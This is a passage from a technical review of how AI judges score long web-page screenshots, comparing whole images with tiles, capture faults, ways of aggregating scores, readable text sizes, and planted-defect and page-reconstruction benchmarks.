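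Some evidence from other tasks suggests that tiles work better with an overview. *Image Tiling for High-Resolution Reasoning* (2025) tested tile grids with and without a view of the whole image. On MMVet, a test of mixed visual skills, a 3×3 grid with the overview scored 29.5%, against 28.3% without tiling. In a test of whether models report objects that aren't there, a 3×3 grid without the overview did poorly. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs, all the tiled versions did worse than the untiled one, so adding an overview did not compensate for splitting the text across tiles. The differences are small, and none of the tests involved web pages.

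Sending the same content twice can also cause errors. In an example from *LookWise* (2026), a model given an image of a street sign correctly answers that speeding is prohibited. When it also receives a close-up of the words "SLOW DOWN!", it answers that slowing down is prohibited. A close-up of a web page could similarly lead a judge to give one element too much weight, such as a minor flaw in the most striking tile.

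### Faults in the capture

The screenshot tool introduces some apparent defects before anyone crops or cuts the image. CrossBrowserTesting's *Understanding full-page screenshots* describes a tool that scrolls down the page, captures each viewport and stitches the captures together. Menus and banners that stay in place during scrolling then repeat down the stitched image. On the example page, a fixed menu could appear seven times.

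Whether a repeated menu looks wrong depends on how the evaluator presents the capture. If each tile matches one scroll position, a menu at the top of every tile is what a visitor would see. In one tall image, or in tiles that begin at other heights, the menu interrupts the content. It can also hide content. If the tool scrolls a full viewport each time, an 80-pixel menu hides up to 480 pixels of the example page, about 6%. SavePage avoids the repetition by temporarily changing how the browser positions fixed elements, so that each appears only once.

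Many pages delay loading images until the visitor scrolls near them, so a tool that captures the whole page without scrolling may never trigger the loading. Bartolome, writing on HelpWithWeb, describes captures 10,000 pixels tall in which the first screen was perfect and everything below it was white. The files opened normally and looked plausible as thumbnails.

If the screenshot tool fails to load a page's images, a judge can't distinguish the result from a broken page. The judge that Dou and colleagues use would be following its instructions if it marked the page down for rendering health.

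Wang and colleagues scroll through the whole page before capturing it, which triggers the delayed loading. Zhao and colleagues exclude pages that keep adding content indefinitely and check every reference screenshot by hand. Manual checking is feasible for 490 reference pages, but much less feasible for the many thousands of pages a model generates during training.

Elements whose height depends on the window create a third kind of fault. An opening banner set to 100% of the viewport's height is 1,080 pixels tall in a normal window. Some tools take a full-page capture by enlarging the window to the height of the page. If the browser then recalculates the layout, the banner can grow to 7,560 pixels and push everything else down. The judge would then be scoring a layout that no visitor sees, and higher resolution or better cuts would not help.

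### What no single tile shows

A judge that scores each tile separately misses some qualities of the page, even if the capture and tiling are perfect. It cannot see the order of the sections, so a pricing table can look excellent in its own tile even if it comes after the footer. It also cannot notice that tiles two and six contain the same testimonials.

Cutting a page into tiles can also hide inconsistent styling. Two of the eight scores in *AUV-Bench* concern consistency. One covers whether components with the same function follow the same rules, and the other covers whether corners, shadows, borders and icons look alike across the page. Cards with 8-pixel rounded corners near the top and 16-pixel corners near the bottom may each look fine alone. The overview doesn't help much, because at a scale factor of 0.2 the corners shrink to about 1.6 and 3.2 pixels. To catch the mismatch, the judge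 needs both full-size tiles in the same request.

Rhythm and length are also properties of the whole page. Rhythm is how dense and open sections, or large and small ones, follow one another. A single tile might show a generous gap but not that every other gap is half as big. Zhao and colleagues account for length by making page scale one of five dimensions in their fidelity score, along with global layout, section hierarchy, visual styling and information density. A judge that receives one tile cannot score page scale unless the evaluator supplies the total height as text.

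Fidelity judging also requires matching parts of the attempt to parts of the reference. Suppose an attempt copies the reference exactly but inserts an extra 500-pixel section near the top, which moves everything below it down by nearly half a viewport. If the evaluator pairs tiles by position, the lower pairs show different content, and one mistake lowers the score of almost every pair. Matching sections by content before comparing them would avoid this and leave only the extra section unmatched.

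### Turning several scores into one

The simplest rule is to take the mean of the tile or section scores. On a page with eight sections, seven scores of 5 and one score of 1 average 4.5. Four scores of 5 and four of 4 also average 4.5, although the first page has a broken section and the second has only small flaws. A broken section lowers the mean even less on a longer page. If a page has 20 sections and one scores 1 while the rest score 5, the mean is 4.8.

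The minimum makes the broken section decisive, but it does the same for the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge wrongly flags a sound tile 5% of the time, and its errors on different tiles are independent. The chance that it flags at least one tile on a sound page of n tiles is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 30% for seven tiles, 40% for ten and 79% for thirty. So a longer page is more likely to fail even when its quality is the same. To keep the rate for a ten-tile page at 5%, the judge could wrongly flag only about one tile in 200.

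The table applies these rules to three invented pages with eight sections each.

| Page | Section scores | Mean | Minimum | Sections scoring 3 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One broken section | seven 5s, one 1 | 4.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Small flaws in half the sections | four 5s, four 4s | 4.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sound page, one false alarm | seven 5s, one 3 | 4.75 | 3 | 1 |

More scores also create more chances of a false alarm. The judge in Wang and colleagues' system rates every section on nine measures, so a page of ten sections gets 90 scores. If each score had a 1% chance of being wrongly low, about 60% of sound pages would receive at least one such score.

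Wang and colleagues use low scores to decide whether a model should revise the page, and they give the model the feedback on the weak sections. A false alarm here causes an unnecessary edit, which is less serious than ranking a sound page below a broken one. They also compare methods by counting the sections that score 4 or less. This count keeps local faults visible, but it tends to rise with the number of sections, so comparing pages of different lengths requires the proportion of low-scoring sections instead.

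Grading each tile more than once can make the minimum safer to use. If the evaluator takes the median of three gradings for each tile, and the errors are independent, a 5% false-alarm rate per grading becomes 0.7% per tile and about 7% for a ten-tile page. This triples the number of gradings, and it doesn't help when the same feature causes the error each time, as a card cut in half might.

Area weighting gives each score a weight proportional to the height of its tile or section. This keeps a short final tile from counting too much. A page 7,700 pixels tall produces seven full viewport tiles and an eighth only 140 pixels tall, and a plain mean counts all eight equally. But area is a poor measure of importance. If an 80-pixel menu bar on the example page scores 1 and everything else scores 5, the weighted score is 4.96, even though a visitor may be unable to navigate the site.

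When tiles overlap, a defect in the shared strip can lower two scores and so count twice in a mean or a tally of low scores. Double counting doesn't affect the minimum, but going from 7 tiles to 11 gives the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. An evaluator who asks for each defect's position can merge the duplicates before calculating the score.

The alternative is to send all the images in one request. Wang and colleagues send section images in page order, each followed by its text, and ask the judge to score each section while considering the flow between them. Deng and colleagues ask for eight scores for the page as a whole. Either way, the judge can compare distant parts of the page if the model can handle that many images. In 2025, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5 could handle about 50 images, while Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.1 began to do worse beyond 30.

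A single judgement of the whole page can hide a local fault as effectively as averaging tile scores does. Deng and colleagues planted small design flaws in pages, such as a changed font size in some of a group of matching labels, and had two models score the pages before and after. The overall score stayed the same for 83.5% of the pages with Qwen3.7-Plus and 86.4% with Qwen3.8-Max, even though both models received full-size tiles as well as an overview. Many of the flaws were mild enough that only a small change was appropriate, but most scores stayed the same even on the dimension that matched the flaw. The test didn't include other image layouts or separate scores for each tile, so it can't show how much of this insensitivity comes from scoring the page as a whole.

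## Experiments on reading small detail and finding planted defects

The calculations so far give the size of text and defects in the image a model receives, but only experiments can show what the model misses. Several recent tests measure how well models read and locate small details at controlled image sizes. For defects on long web pages, the main evidence is one experiment by Wang and colleagues, which changed both the judge's text and its images.

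### Reading and locating at different resolutions

For *VisualWebBench*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2024) wrote 1,534 questions about 1,280-pixel-wide screenshots of pages from 139 websites. They tested three sizes of LLaVA-1.6, an open model, at input resolutions of 336, 448 and 672 pixels. All three scored higher as the resolution rose, with a larger gain from 336 to 448 than from 448 to 672. If the screenshots are scaled by width, 16-pixel text is 4.2, 5.6 and 8.4 pixels high at those resolutions.

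As image resolution falls, models seem to have trouble reading long passages before they have trouble reading headings. The smallest LLaVA-1.5, an older model that takes smaller images, scored 41.0 out of 100 on reading a page's main heading but 5.7 on reading passages of more than 20 words. The smallest LLaVA-1.6 scored 57.3 on headings and 54.8 on passages. Its developers had also improved its general reading ability, so resolution may explain only part of the improvement.

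Current models can answer questions from moderately shrunken pages. In *PIXELRAG*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to tolerate lower resolution. It then answered questions from screenshots of Wikipedia and news articles with up to two thirds fewer tokens and no loss of accuracy. On pages of scientific papers, *DR Pixel* (2026) reports that lower resolution cut input tokens by 30% to 48% and reduced accuracy by 1 to 4 points. Using a third of the tokens means shrinking each side to about 58%, which leaves 16-pixel text 9 pixels high. Most of the limits described earlier shrink a seven-viewport page far more than that.

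Success at finding one small element on a screen depends more on the element's size. In *ScaleDiag*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked models to click a described element, first on the full screenshot and then on crops centred on the element. A suitable crop corrected 24.1% of the errors and made only 1.3% of the correct answers wrong. When a crop corrected an error, the element typically filled about 0.32% of the image. Cropping too tightly did harm because it removed useful context.

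A square covering 0.32% of the image is about 81 pixels wide in a 1920×1080 tile and about 215 pixels wide in a single image of the 7,560-pixel example page. Many buttons and icons are smaller than either size. A judge also has a harder task than these models had, because nobody tells it which element to look for or centres the crop on the defect.

Cropping both enlarges the target relative to the image and removes its surroundings. *AdaGround* (2026) separates these effects by enlarging the same crop fourfold, which spreads the target over more visual tokens without adding detail or context. Accuracy rose by 2.6, 6.6 and 0.9 points on three benchmarks, although the last gain could be due to chance. Across all the views, accuracy rose steeply until the target spanned about three tokens, then much more slowly. A model can therefore miss an element because too few tokens cover it, even when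 the image contains all the original detail.

### The smallest text that current models can read

In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) measured how large text must be for seven current models to read it. Each image showed a random five-character code in black on a white label, ringed in red on a plain grey background. The capitals were 4 to 128 pixels high, and the images ranged from 1024×768 to 8000×6000 pixels. A model's "readable size" was the capital height at which it read half the codes exactly. If errors in the five characters are independent, this means reading about 87% of single characters correctly.

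On the smallest image, every model's readable size was 6 pixels or less. On the largest, Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed capitals 12.0 pixels high and Claude Haiku 5.5 needed 14.4, because Claude's resizing rule had shrunk the image to 2212×1659. In the image the models received, those capitals were only 3.3 and 4.0 pixels high.

Capitals in common web fonts are about 70% as tall as the font size, so these results can be compared with the example page. The table assumes that OpenAI applies its 2,500-patch limit to tall pages the same way for both its models.

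| Model and input limit | Capitals in 16-pixel text, whole example page in one image | Capitals read half the time, largest test image after resizing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, high-resolution tier | 3.8 px | 4.0 px |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, high-resolution tier | 3.8 px | 3.3 px |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, standard-tier limits | 2.3 px | 3.9 px |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, standard-tier limits | 2.3 px | 3.4 px |
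| GPT-6 Luna, "high" | 4.7 px | 4.1 px |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, "high" | 4.7 px | 3.6 px |

The rough minimum font size of 10 pixels suggested earlier is therefore too strict for current models. Across the test images, these four models read half the codes at font sizes of about 5 to 7 pixels. Body text on the example page would be borderline on Claude's high-resolution tier and mostly unreadable at the standard limits. This comparison is approximate because real words are easier to guess than random codes, but a page also has pale text, busy backgrounds and no red ring.

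Reading a letter is also easier than answering a question about a small object. Vohra and Xu asked Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet 601 such questions about large photographs, once with the whole photograph and once with an overview and up to nine tiles. Tiles raised accuracy by 14.5 points for Haiku and 11.1 for Sonnet. The gains were 16.8 and 17.2 points on the photographs that Claude had shrunk, about half of the total, and 12.2 and 5.3 points on those it received at full size.

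Those last two gains can't come from restoring lost pixels. Vohra and Xu think tiles also help because the object fills more of each image, which fits the result from enlarging crops in *AdaGround*. If scores improve when an evaluator switches from a shrunken page to tiles, resolution may not explain all of the improvement.

Claude and Gemini answered some questions correctly with tiles but not with the whole photograph. When given the whole photograph, both chose "cannot tell" on about half of these questions. Gemini gave a confident wrong answer on 43% to 48% of them, and Claude on 5% to 9%. A prompt that requires a score for every criterion doesn't let a judge answer "cannot tell", so an evaluator may want to add that option.

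### Full-page screenshots against section screenshots

In the planted-defect test introduced earlier, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 label each section as degraded or clean. Text defects changed font size, colour or readability, layout defects distorted spacing, alignment or position, and media defects resized or stretched images and videos.

In one condition, GPT-5 received the raw HTML and a single full-page screenshot. In the other, it received a screenshot of each section and its extracted text and metadata.

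| Defects | Precision: full page | Precision: sections | Recall: full page | Recall: sections | F1: full page | F1: sections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Layout | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Media | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Micro average | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Macro average | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.75 |

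The judge missed about half the defects when given the full-page input and about a fifth when given sections. The share of its alarms that were wrong fell from more than half with the full page to about a fifth with sections. Wang and colleagues don't report how many pages they used or how many defects they planted, so readers can't calculate how uncertain these figures are.

Calculated from precision and recall, the full-page judge raised about 107 alarms for every 100 planted defects, of which 48 were right. The section judge raised about 101, of which 79 were right. The judge therefore reported about as many defects in both conditions, but its reports were right much more often with sections.

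### Why the gain doesn't measure resolution

Part of the difference may come from GPT-5 assigning defects to the wrong section. It had to work out the section boundaries from the HTML when given the full page, whereas the section input came already separated and numbered. If a judge notices a stretched photograph but assigns it to the section above, the scoring counts one missed defect and one false alarm. Such errors would lower both precision and recall without changing the number of alarms, as in the results. A judge that saw poorly and guessed could produce the same pattern, so it's unclear from the results which happened.

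The gain was also nearly the same in every category, at 0.30 for text and 0.31 for both layout and media. If lost detail were the only cause, the gain should have been smaller for defects that survive shrinking. Shrinking a page evenly keeps its proportions, so a photograph stretched to 1.5 times its proper width looks just as stretched at a quarter of the size. A cause that affects all three categories, such as clearer section boundaries, would fit the similar gains better. But the planted defects may have differed in how visible they were, and a small photograph can become too small to judge when the page is shrunk.

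The full-page judge also had the page's HTML, which usually contains or links to the font sizes, colours and image dimensions that a page uses. GPT-5 may therefore have had clues to some defects in the code even where the screenshot was blurred. It still missed most of the text and media defects, possibly because the relevant lines were hard to find in a long file. With the section input, it did not have to search the whole file.

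Another difference between the published prompts is that the full-page prompt includes an instruction to examine each section "using its dedicated screenshot", although the judge receives only one screenshot of the whole page. This instruction could have confused the full-page judge if Wang and colleagues kept it in the experiment. They may have used other wording to get the degraded-or-clean labels, because both published prompts are written to get scores from 1 to 5.

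Resolution probably did contribute. Under GPT-5's resizing rule, body text on the example page would be 4.3 pixels high in the full-page image, compared with 11.4 pixels in a single viewport. Capitals in the full-page image would be about 3 pixels high, too small for any of the models in the table above to read even half the time. How much GPT-5 lost on the actual test pages depends on their heights, which Wang and colleagues don't report.

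### The ablation and one round of revision

In an ablation, Wang and colleagues varied the judge's input, gave its feedback to a model, and measured how much one round of revision improved pages written by Gemini 2.5. Section screenshots with extracted text produced the largest improvement. A full-page screenshot alone made the pages worse, with more errors in matching images to text and in image proportions. Adding the extracted text to the full-page screenshot gave moderate improvements, but alignment and image proportions still lagged behind.

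The most useful comparison is between the two versions with extracted text, because it removes the difference between raw HTML and organized text. The remaining gap suggests that the form of the images matters, but the section screenshots were both sharper and already divided, so we can't separate the effect of resolution from that of division. The ablation also measured the quality of revised pages rather than the number of planted defects the judge found, so we can't use it to determine how much of the 0.32 gain in F1 came from the images.

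*Loud and Clear* (2026) separates the effect of text from that of images more cleanly, in question answering over documents. It kept the page images the same and added text extracted from selected regions, which raised accuracy by 2.1 points on one benchmark and 0.6 on another. These gains are small, but they show why an experiment on images has to hold the text fixed.

The effect was much smaller on revision than on detecting planted defects. The table gives the average number of low scores per page, summed across the nine measures that Wang and colleagues used.

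| Model that wrote the page | Before revision | After full-page feedback | After section feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 11.8 | 12.1 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 18.0 | 16.6 | 15.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.9 | 11.5 | 10.9 |

Section feedback reduced the number of low scores by 8% to 15%. Full-page feedback reduced it by 8% for GPT-5 and 3% for Gemini, and slightly increased it for Claude. The biggest difference was in image placement on GPT-5's pages, where low scores fell from 1.49 per page to 1.24 with full-page feedback and 0.72 with section feedback.

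Alignment and spacing accounted for more than half of all low scores and barely improved. On GPT-5's pages, low spacing scores fell from 5.30 to 4.94 with full-page feedback and 4.91 with section feedback. Yet the section judge was better at finding planted defects in layout than in any other category, with an F1 of 0.90. Flaws models produce themselves may be subtler than planted ones, or harder to repair once found. The scoring may also favour section feedback, because the same section-based method produced the feedback and scored the revised pages.

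Section feedback didn't cost much more than full-page feedback. For 100 pages at 2025 prices, writing and revising with GPT-5 cost about $27 with section feedback and $22 with full-page feedback. With Claude Opus 4.1, section feedback was slightly cheaper, at $195 compared with $201.

GPT-6 Astra can now take the example page at full size on its "original" setting, so repeating the defect test with a current model would remove one of the main differences between the conditions. No one appears to have published such a repeat.

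### Defects that judges miss at full size

Tests on shorter screens show how well current judges find defects when shrinking is not a problem. *ScreenProof* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) planted faults in the code of phone pages and asked judges to draw a box around anything wrong, without showing them a reference design. The screenshots are 720×1600 pixels, which Claude's high-resolution tier and GPT-6.1 Sol's default setting keep at full size.

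The judges still missed many faults. Claude Opus 5.5 found 49% of general faults, such as overlapping elements, text running off the screen and poor contrast. It also reported problems on 62% of clean real screenshots and 82% of clean generated ones. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest F1 of the commercial judges, 0.37. It found 38% of general faults and flagged 18% of clean screenshots.

These scores aren't directly comparable with the 0.78 from section screenshots. Sun and colleagues counted a fault as found only if the judge's box closely overlapped the true one, while Wang's judge only had to name the right section and category. With a looser overlap rule, Argon's F1 rose to 0.43. A manual check of 481 test items found 85 with wrong labels, but removing them changed no judge's F1 by more than 0.01.

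At the same resolution, detection rates varied widely with the kind of fault. Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol found 86% and 100% of words broken in the middle, but only 17% and 27% of labels whose letters touched. The commercial judges found 5% to 19% of icons taken from another design system. Many of those icons look normal unless the viewer knows the system's conventions, so more pixels would not help judges find them.

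Training helped without any change in image size. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on pages with planted faults, and its F1 rose from 0.04 to 0.48. They trained only the language part of the model and left the image encoder unchanged. The encoded images must therefore have contained enough information to find many of the faults, but the untrained model had failed to use it.

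The same study shows that a successful repair is poor evidence that the defect was detected. Sun's team gave GPT-6.1 Sol the code and screenshot of 85 pages, each with one element whose style didn't match the rest. With no hint about what was wrong, the model repaired 95% of them, but it also altered 12% of the clean pages in a separate set. When it received Argon's findings and an instruction to change nothing else, it repaired only 55%, because findings about the wrong element kept it from fixing the real fault. Whether a judge's feedback improves or spoils a revision can therefore have little to do with how well the judge sees the page.

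### A test that would isolate resolution

A controlled test would use one judge, one prompt and one set of planted defects, and change only the image treatment. The judge needs to accept long pages at full size, as GPT-6 Astra does. With the seven-viewport example page, five treatments would separate the main effects. The token counts below are based on 32×32 patches, before OpenAI's billing multiplier.

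| Image treatment | Original detail kept? | Images | Visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole page at full size | yes | 1 | 14,220 |
| Whole page shrunk to one third | no | 1 | 1,580 |
| Whole page shrunk, then enlarged to its original size | no | 1 | 14,220 |
| Seven full-size tiles | yes | 7 | 14,280 |
| Seven tiles cut from the shrunk and enlarged page | no | 7 | 14,280 |

Comparing the full-size page with the page that was shrunk and then enlarged would measure the effect of losing detail, since both have the same dimensions and token count. Comparing the shrunk page before and after enlargement would show whether extra tokens help without new detail. The full-size page and the full-size tiles contain the same pixels, so any difference in the judge's results would come from dividing the page. The blurred tiles would show whether lost detail matters as much when the judge sees the page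 in pieces.

Every treatment should include the same original request and the same numbered list of sections, with the first few words of each. The judge could then report a defect by section number instead of guessing at boundaries or converting coordinates between images of different sizes. The main test should leave out the page's code, because the judge could find a wrong font size there without seeing it in the image. A second run could add the code to every treatment. The cuts between tiles should avoid the planted defects, so that tiling isn't penalized for splitting a card.

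The defects should come in several sizes. Misalignments of 2, 4, 8 and 16 pixels become 0.7, 1.3, 2.7 and 5.3 pixels on a page shrunk to one third. If lost detail causes the judge to miss defects, recall should fall most for the smallest ones. A missing section or a large stretched photograph can serve as a control, since shrinking should barely affect it. The evaluator should score separately whether the judge detected a defect and whether it named the right section.

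The test also needs undamaged pages, to measure false alarms. Sun and colleagues add a harder kind of clean page, where they apply the same change to every similar element. If all the labels have equally wide letter spacing, the page is consistent and the judge shouldn't report any of them as a fault. *WebRISE* (2026), a benchmark of generated web pages, checks its judges on 100 pairs of original and damaged pages, and this test could use similar pairs.

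Using the same defects under every treatment reduces the number needed. If a judge finds 50% of defects under one treatment and 60% under another, an experiment with separate sets of defects needs about 385 per treatment for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If both treatments use the same defects, and the judge finds 15% only under the better treatment and 5% only under the worse one, about 150 are enough. Defects on the same page are not fully independent, so it is safer to plant one per copy of a page.

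Each treatment also needs repeated runs. When Sun and colleagues ran the same judge twice with identical settings on 138 pages, F1 changed by as much as 0.08. A researcher relying on a single run of that size could easily mistake random variation for a modest effect of resolution.

A long page may distract a judge even when nothing shrinks, so page length needs to be tested separately. *ScaleDiag* keeps the target screenshot at its original size and surrounds it with unrelated screenshots. An evaluator could adapt this by adding defect-free sections below a defect and sending every version at full size. If recall still fell as the page grew, higher input limits alone would not solve the problem.

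## One long image or several tiles: results from reproducing real pages

In *LongWebBench*, Zhao and colleagues had 13 models rebuild the benchmark's 490 long web pages in code, once from a single tall screenshot and once from viewport tiles. They varied the images only for these models, not for the judge.

The results are still relevant to judging, because a judge that receives tiles must also read each one, keep track of their order and treat them as parts of one page. But a model reproducing a page may understand the screenshot and still fail to write enough code, a problem a judge doesn't have because its answer is short. GPT-4o could write at most 16,384 tokens per page, and its score for matching the page's length stayed near 2 out of 10 with either input.

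### What the scores cover

GPT-4o was also the judge. It compared full-page captures of each rebuilt page and the original, and scored five dimensions from 0 to 10, which were averaged for the overall score. It always received whole pages, so under OpenAI's resizing rule for that model, body text on a seven-viewport page would be 4.3 pixels high. Zhao and colleagues told it to accept placeholder text as long as the rebuilt page kept the layout.

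The scores therefore mainly reflect structure and general appearance, so a model could read much more small text from tiles and score only slightly higher. For a judge that has to check prices or labels, tiles may help more than these results suggest.

### Models that accepted both kinds of input

Eight models accepted at least 99% of the pages both as one long image and as tiles. Seven of them scored higher with tiles, while GLM-4.1V-9B scored far worse with them, for a reason explained below. The table shows how the seven models' scores changed on the travel pages, which are mostly short, and on the much longer reference and documentation pages.

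| Model | One image | Tiles | Change, all pages | Change, travel pages | Change, reference pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.77 | 7.22 | +0.45 | +0.19 | +1.52 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.36 | 6.53 | +0.17 | −0.08 | +0.61 |
| GLM-4.6V | 5.66 | 5.96 | +0.30 | −0.19 | +1.86 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 5.10 | 5.85 | +0.75 | +0.38 | +2.63 |
| InternVL3-78B | 3.40 | 3.62 | +0.22 | +0.22 | +0.89 |
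| GPT-4o | 3.23 | 3.53 | +0.30 | +0.08 | +0.53 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 2.87 | 3.12 | +0.25 | −0.32 | +0.36 |

The overall gains are modest, and Zhao and colleagues give no margins of error for them, so the smallest could be due to chance. Some of GLM-4.6V's gain may also come from producing valid HTML more often (88% of pages with tiles, 84% with whole images) rather than from more accurate perception of the page. That rate hardly changed for Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-235B, so their gains are better evidence that tiles helped.

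### Most of the benefit is on long pages

Zhao and colleagues also grouped the results by page length. Scores generally fell as pages got longer. Tiling reduced the decline, but the models still did worse on very long pages.

The benefit of tiles is uneven across the two categories in the table. On travel pages, three of the seven models did slightly worse with tiles and none gained more than 0.38. On reference pages, all seven improved, and Qwen3-VL-235B rose from 3.40 to 6.03. Leaving out the reference pages reduces GLM-4.6V's overall gain from 0.30 to about 0.05, Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.45 to 0.26, and Qwen's from 0.75 to 0.44.

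For both Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-235B, reference pages scored worst of the seven categories with whole images but third best with tiles. Much of their difficulty must therefore have come from the single image. Reference pages differ from travel pages in more than length and might be harder to rebuild, but if that were the main reason for their low scores, they should have stayed near the bottom with tiles.

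Alibaba's resizing rule fits this pattern. If the Qwen model ran with the default cap, 16-pixel text would be 8 pixels high on a five-viewport page and 4.5 pixels high on a 16-viewport page. Current models can comfortably read 8-pixel text, but 4.5 pixels is at or below the limit that Vohra and Xu found for most of the models they tested. An evaluator whose pages are all three to five viewports long may therefore gain little from tiling, at least for judging structure.

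### Claude's apparent jump

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the largest score increase with tiles, from 3.81 to 6.74, almost entirely because Zhao and colleagues gave a zero to every page whose image was rejected. Anthropic's service accepted only 275 of the 490 whole screenshots (56.12%), probably because of its 8,000-pixel limit.

Dividing the reported score by the share of accepted pages gives the average on those pages:

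3.81 / 0.5612 = 6.79

The failure rates support this reading. With whole images, Sonnet failed on global layout for 43.88% of pages, exactly the share of rejected images. It therefore didn't fail on layout for any page whose image was accepted.

The same correction applies to the four other models with notable numbers of rejections.

| Model | Whole images accepted | Reported score, one image | Average on accepted pages | Score with tiles, all pages |
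|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.12% | 3.81 | 6.79 | 6.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 56.12% | 3.84 | 6.84 | 6.43 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 76.33% | 3.66 | 4.80 | 4.77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.71% | 6.50 | 6.79 | 6.14 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 95.71% | 3.47 | 3.63 | 3.95 |

The last two columns cover different pages, so they don't show that Sonnet did equally well with one image and with tiles. The accepted pages were probably shorter and easier, while the tile score includes all the long pages. Sonnet's average on reference pages was 0.29 with whole images, which is what it would get if Anthropic had accepted about three of the 70.

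If Sonnet averaged 7.2 with tiles on the 275 accepted pages, its overall average of 6.74 would imply 6.15 on the other 215. A drop of that size is plausible on much longer pages, and in that case tiles would be 0.4 points better than whole images on the same 275 pages. Testing this would require scores for those pages under both inputs.

For Claude Opus 4.5 on travel pages, however, the published averages are enough to compare the two methods. Opus scored 6.67 with whole images and 6.49 with tiles across the 70 pages. Pages rejected as whole images add nothing to the whole-image total and can't lower the tile total, so Opus must have scored higher with one image on the travel pages it could see whole. The difference is small and concerns one model and one category, but it shows that tiles don't always help.

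Anthropic's standard-tier limits also meant that the accepted images were heavily shrunk. On a page between three viewports and 8,000 pixels tall, 16-pixel text reaches Claude only about 3 to 7 pixels high. Sonnet still averaged 6.79, close to its score when tiles covered the full page. This is further evidence that a model can do well on this benchmark without reading much of the body text.

Rejections have a similar effect in tests on photographs. Vohra and Xu found that tiling raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy from 50.7% to 83.7%, a far larger gain than for Claude or Gemini, because it avoided image rejections. Scoring a rejected page as zero penalizes the page for the judge's input limit. It is better to report the rejection rate separately and compare image treatments only on pages that the judge accepted under both.

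Leaving out rejected pages without comment can instead make tiles look worse. Zhao and colleagues also tested whether rebuilt pages worked, using 507 tasks on 129 pages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 59.4% of the tasks on pages it had built from whole images and 55.5% on pages built from tiles. But the published success rates per page are consistent with 22 successes out of 101 pages for whole images and 22 out of 128 for tiles. The whole-image result therefore seems to leave out about 27 pages, probably the longest, which could explain its higher success rate. For the other three models, the task success rate differed by at most about 2 percentage points between whole images and tiles.

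### Failures to put the tiles together

Tiles made GPT-5.2 worse at reproducing the length of a page. Its score for page scale fell from 7.02 to 5.33, and its failure rate on that dimension rose from 18% to 41%. The true drop is probably larger, since the first score includes 21 rejected pages. This dimension accounts for 0.34 of the 0.36 points GPT-5.2 lost overall.

GPT-5.2's visual styling score rose from 6.00 to 6.45, more than the rejections can explain. The model may therefore have picked up local details better from the tiles but misjudged the page's length. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it has trouble integrating several images.

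The difference in prompts is another possible explanation. Both versions included the original page's height in pixels and an instruction to come close to it. The tile version added instructions to leave any remaining difference rather than extend the page just to reach that height, and to include shared content only once because neighbouring tiles might overlap. A model that followed these instructions too strictly might have dropped content that the page really does repeat. But Gemini 3 Pro's page-scale score rose from 6.65 to 7.12 with the same wording, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation unless the two models interpreted it differently.

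For their own judge, Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the heights of both pages as numbers.

GLM-4.1V-9B fell much further, from 4.87 to 0.94. Zhao and colleagues inspected its output and found that it often tried to build a whole website, as if each tile were a separate page, even though they had stated several times in the prompt that all the images came from one continuous page. GLM-4.6V received the same prompt and improved, so at least one model in the family could handle the format.

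An automatic check for broken output would have missed this failure, because GLM-4.1V-9B still produced valid HTML 83% of the time with tiles, compared with 85% with whole images. A judge that made the same mistake could be just as hard to catch, because its score would look ordinary. For example, it might mark a tile down for lacking a menu or footer that appears elsewhere on the page. Before using a new judge, an evaluator could give it tiles from a few known pages and ask how many pages they show and which sections appear, in order.

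### Evidence from systems that split pages

Several systems turn screenshots into code by cutting them into blocks, having a model describe or code each block, and joining the results. Most comparisons with whole-page prompting can't isolate the effect of the images, because the prompts, the number of model calls and the amount of code per call change too. *Automatically Generating UI Code from Screenshot* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents an early example, DCGen, which shows the model the screenshot with a red box around the block it should describe. The box adds no detail, so DCGen's advantage over whole-page prompting can't come from sharper images.

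A smaller test in the same study did change the image, by cropping it. GPT-4o rebuilt 12 well-known websites from full screenshots and left out 1,450 of their 1,699 elements. When Wan and colleagues cropped the screenshots to individual missing elements, the model produced them. For elements it had distorted or misplaced, cropping raised the average similarity to the original from 73.7% to 76.0%.

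This shows that GPT-4o could draw the missing elements, but not necessarily that it had failed to detect them in the full screenshot. With a crop, it only had to write code for one element. In the study's main experiments, GPT-4o could write at most 4,096 tokens at a time, too few for many complete pages. The 2.3-point gain on distorted and misplaced elements is less likely to be explained by having less code to write, but it is small.

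In *LaTCoder*, Gui, Wang and colleagues (2025) cut 128 pages with complex layouts along plain-coloured lines, then merged any block below a minimum area into its neighbour. To change only how the pages were divided, they varied that minimum and kept GPT-4o and the rest of the system the same. In the table, "visual score" combines how well the blocks, text, colours and positions match the original, and pixel error is the average difference in colour value, so lower is better.

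| Minimum block area | Visual score | Pixel error |
|---|---|---|
| 100×100 pixels | 0.75 | 37.07 |
| 200×200 pixels | 0.76 | 36.56 |
| 300×300 pixels | 0.80 | 36.80 |
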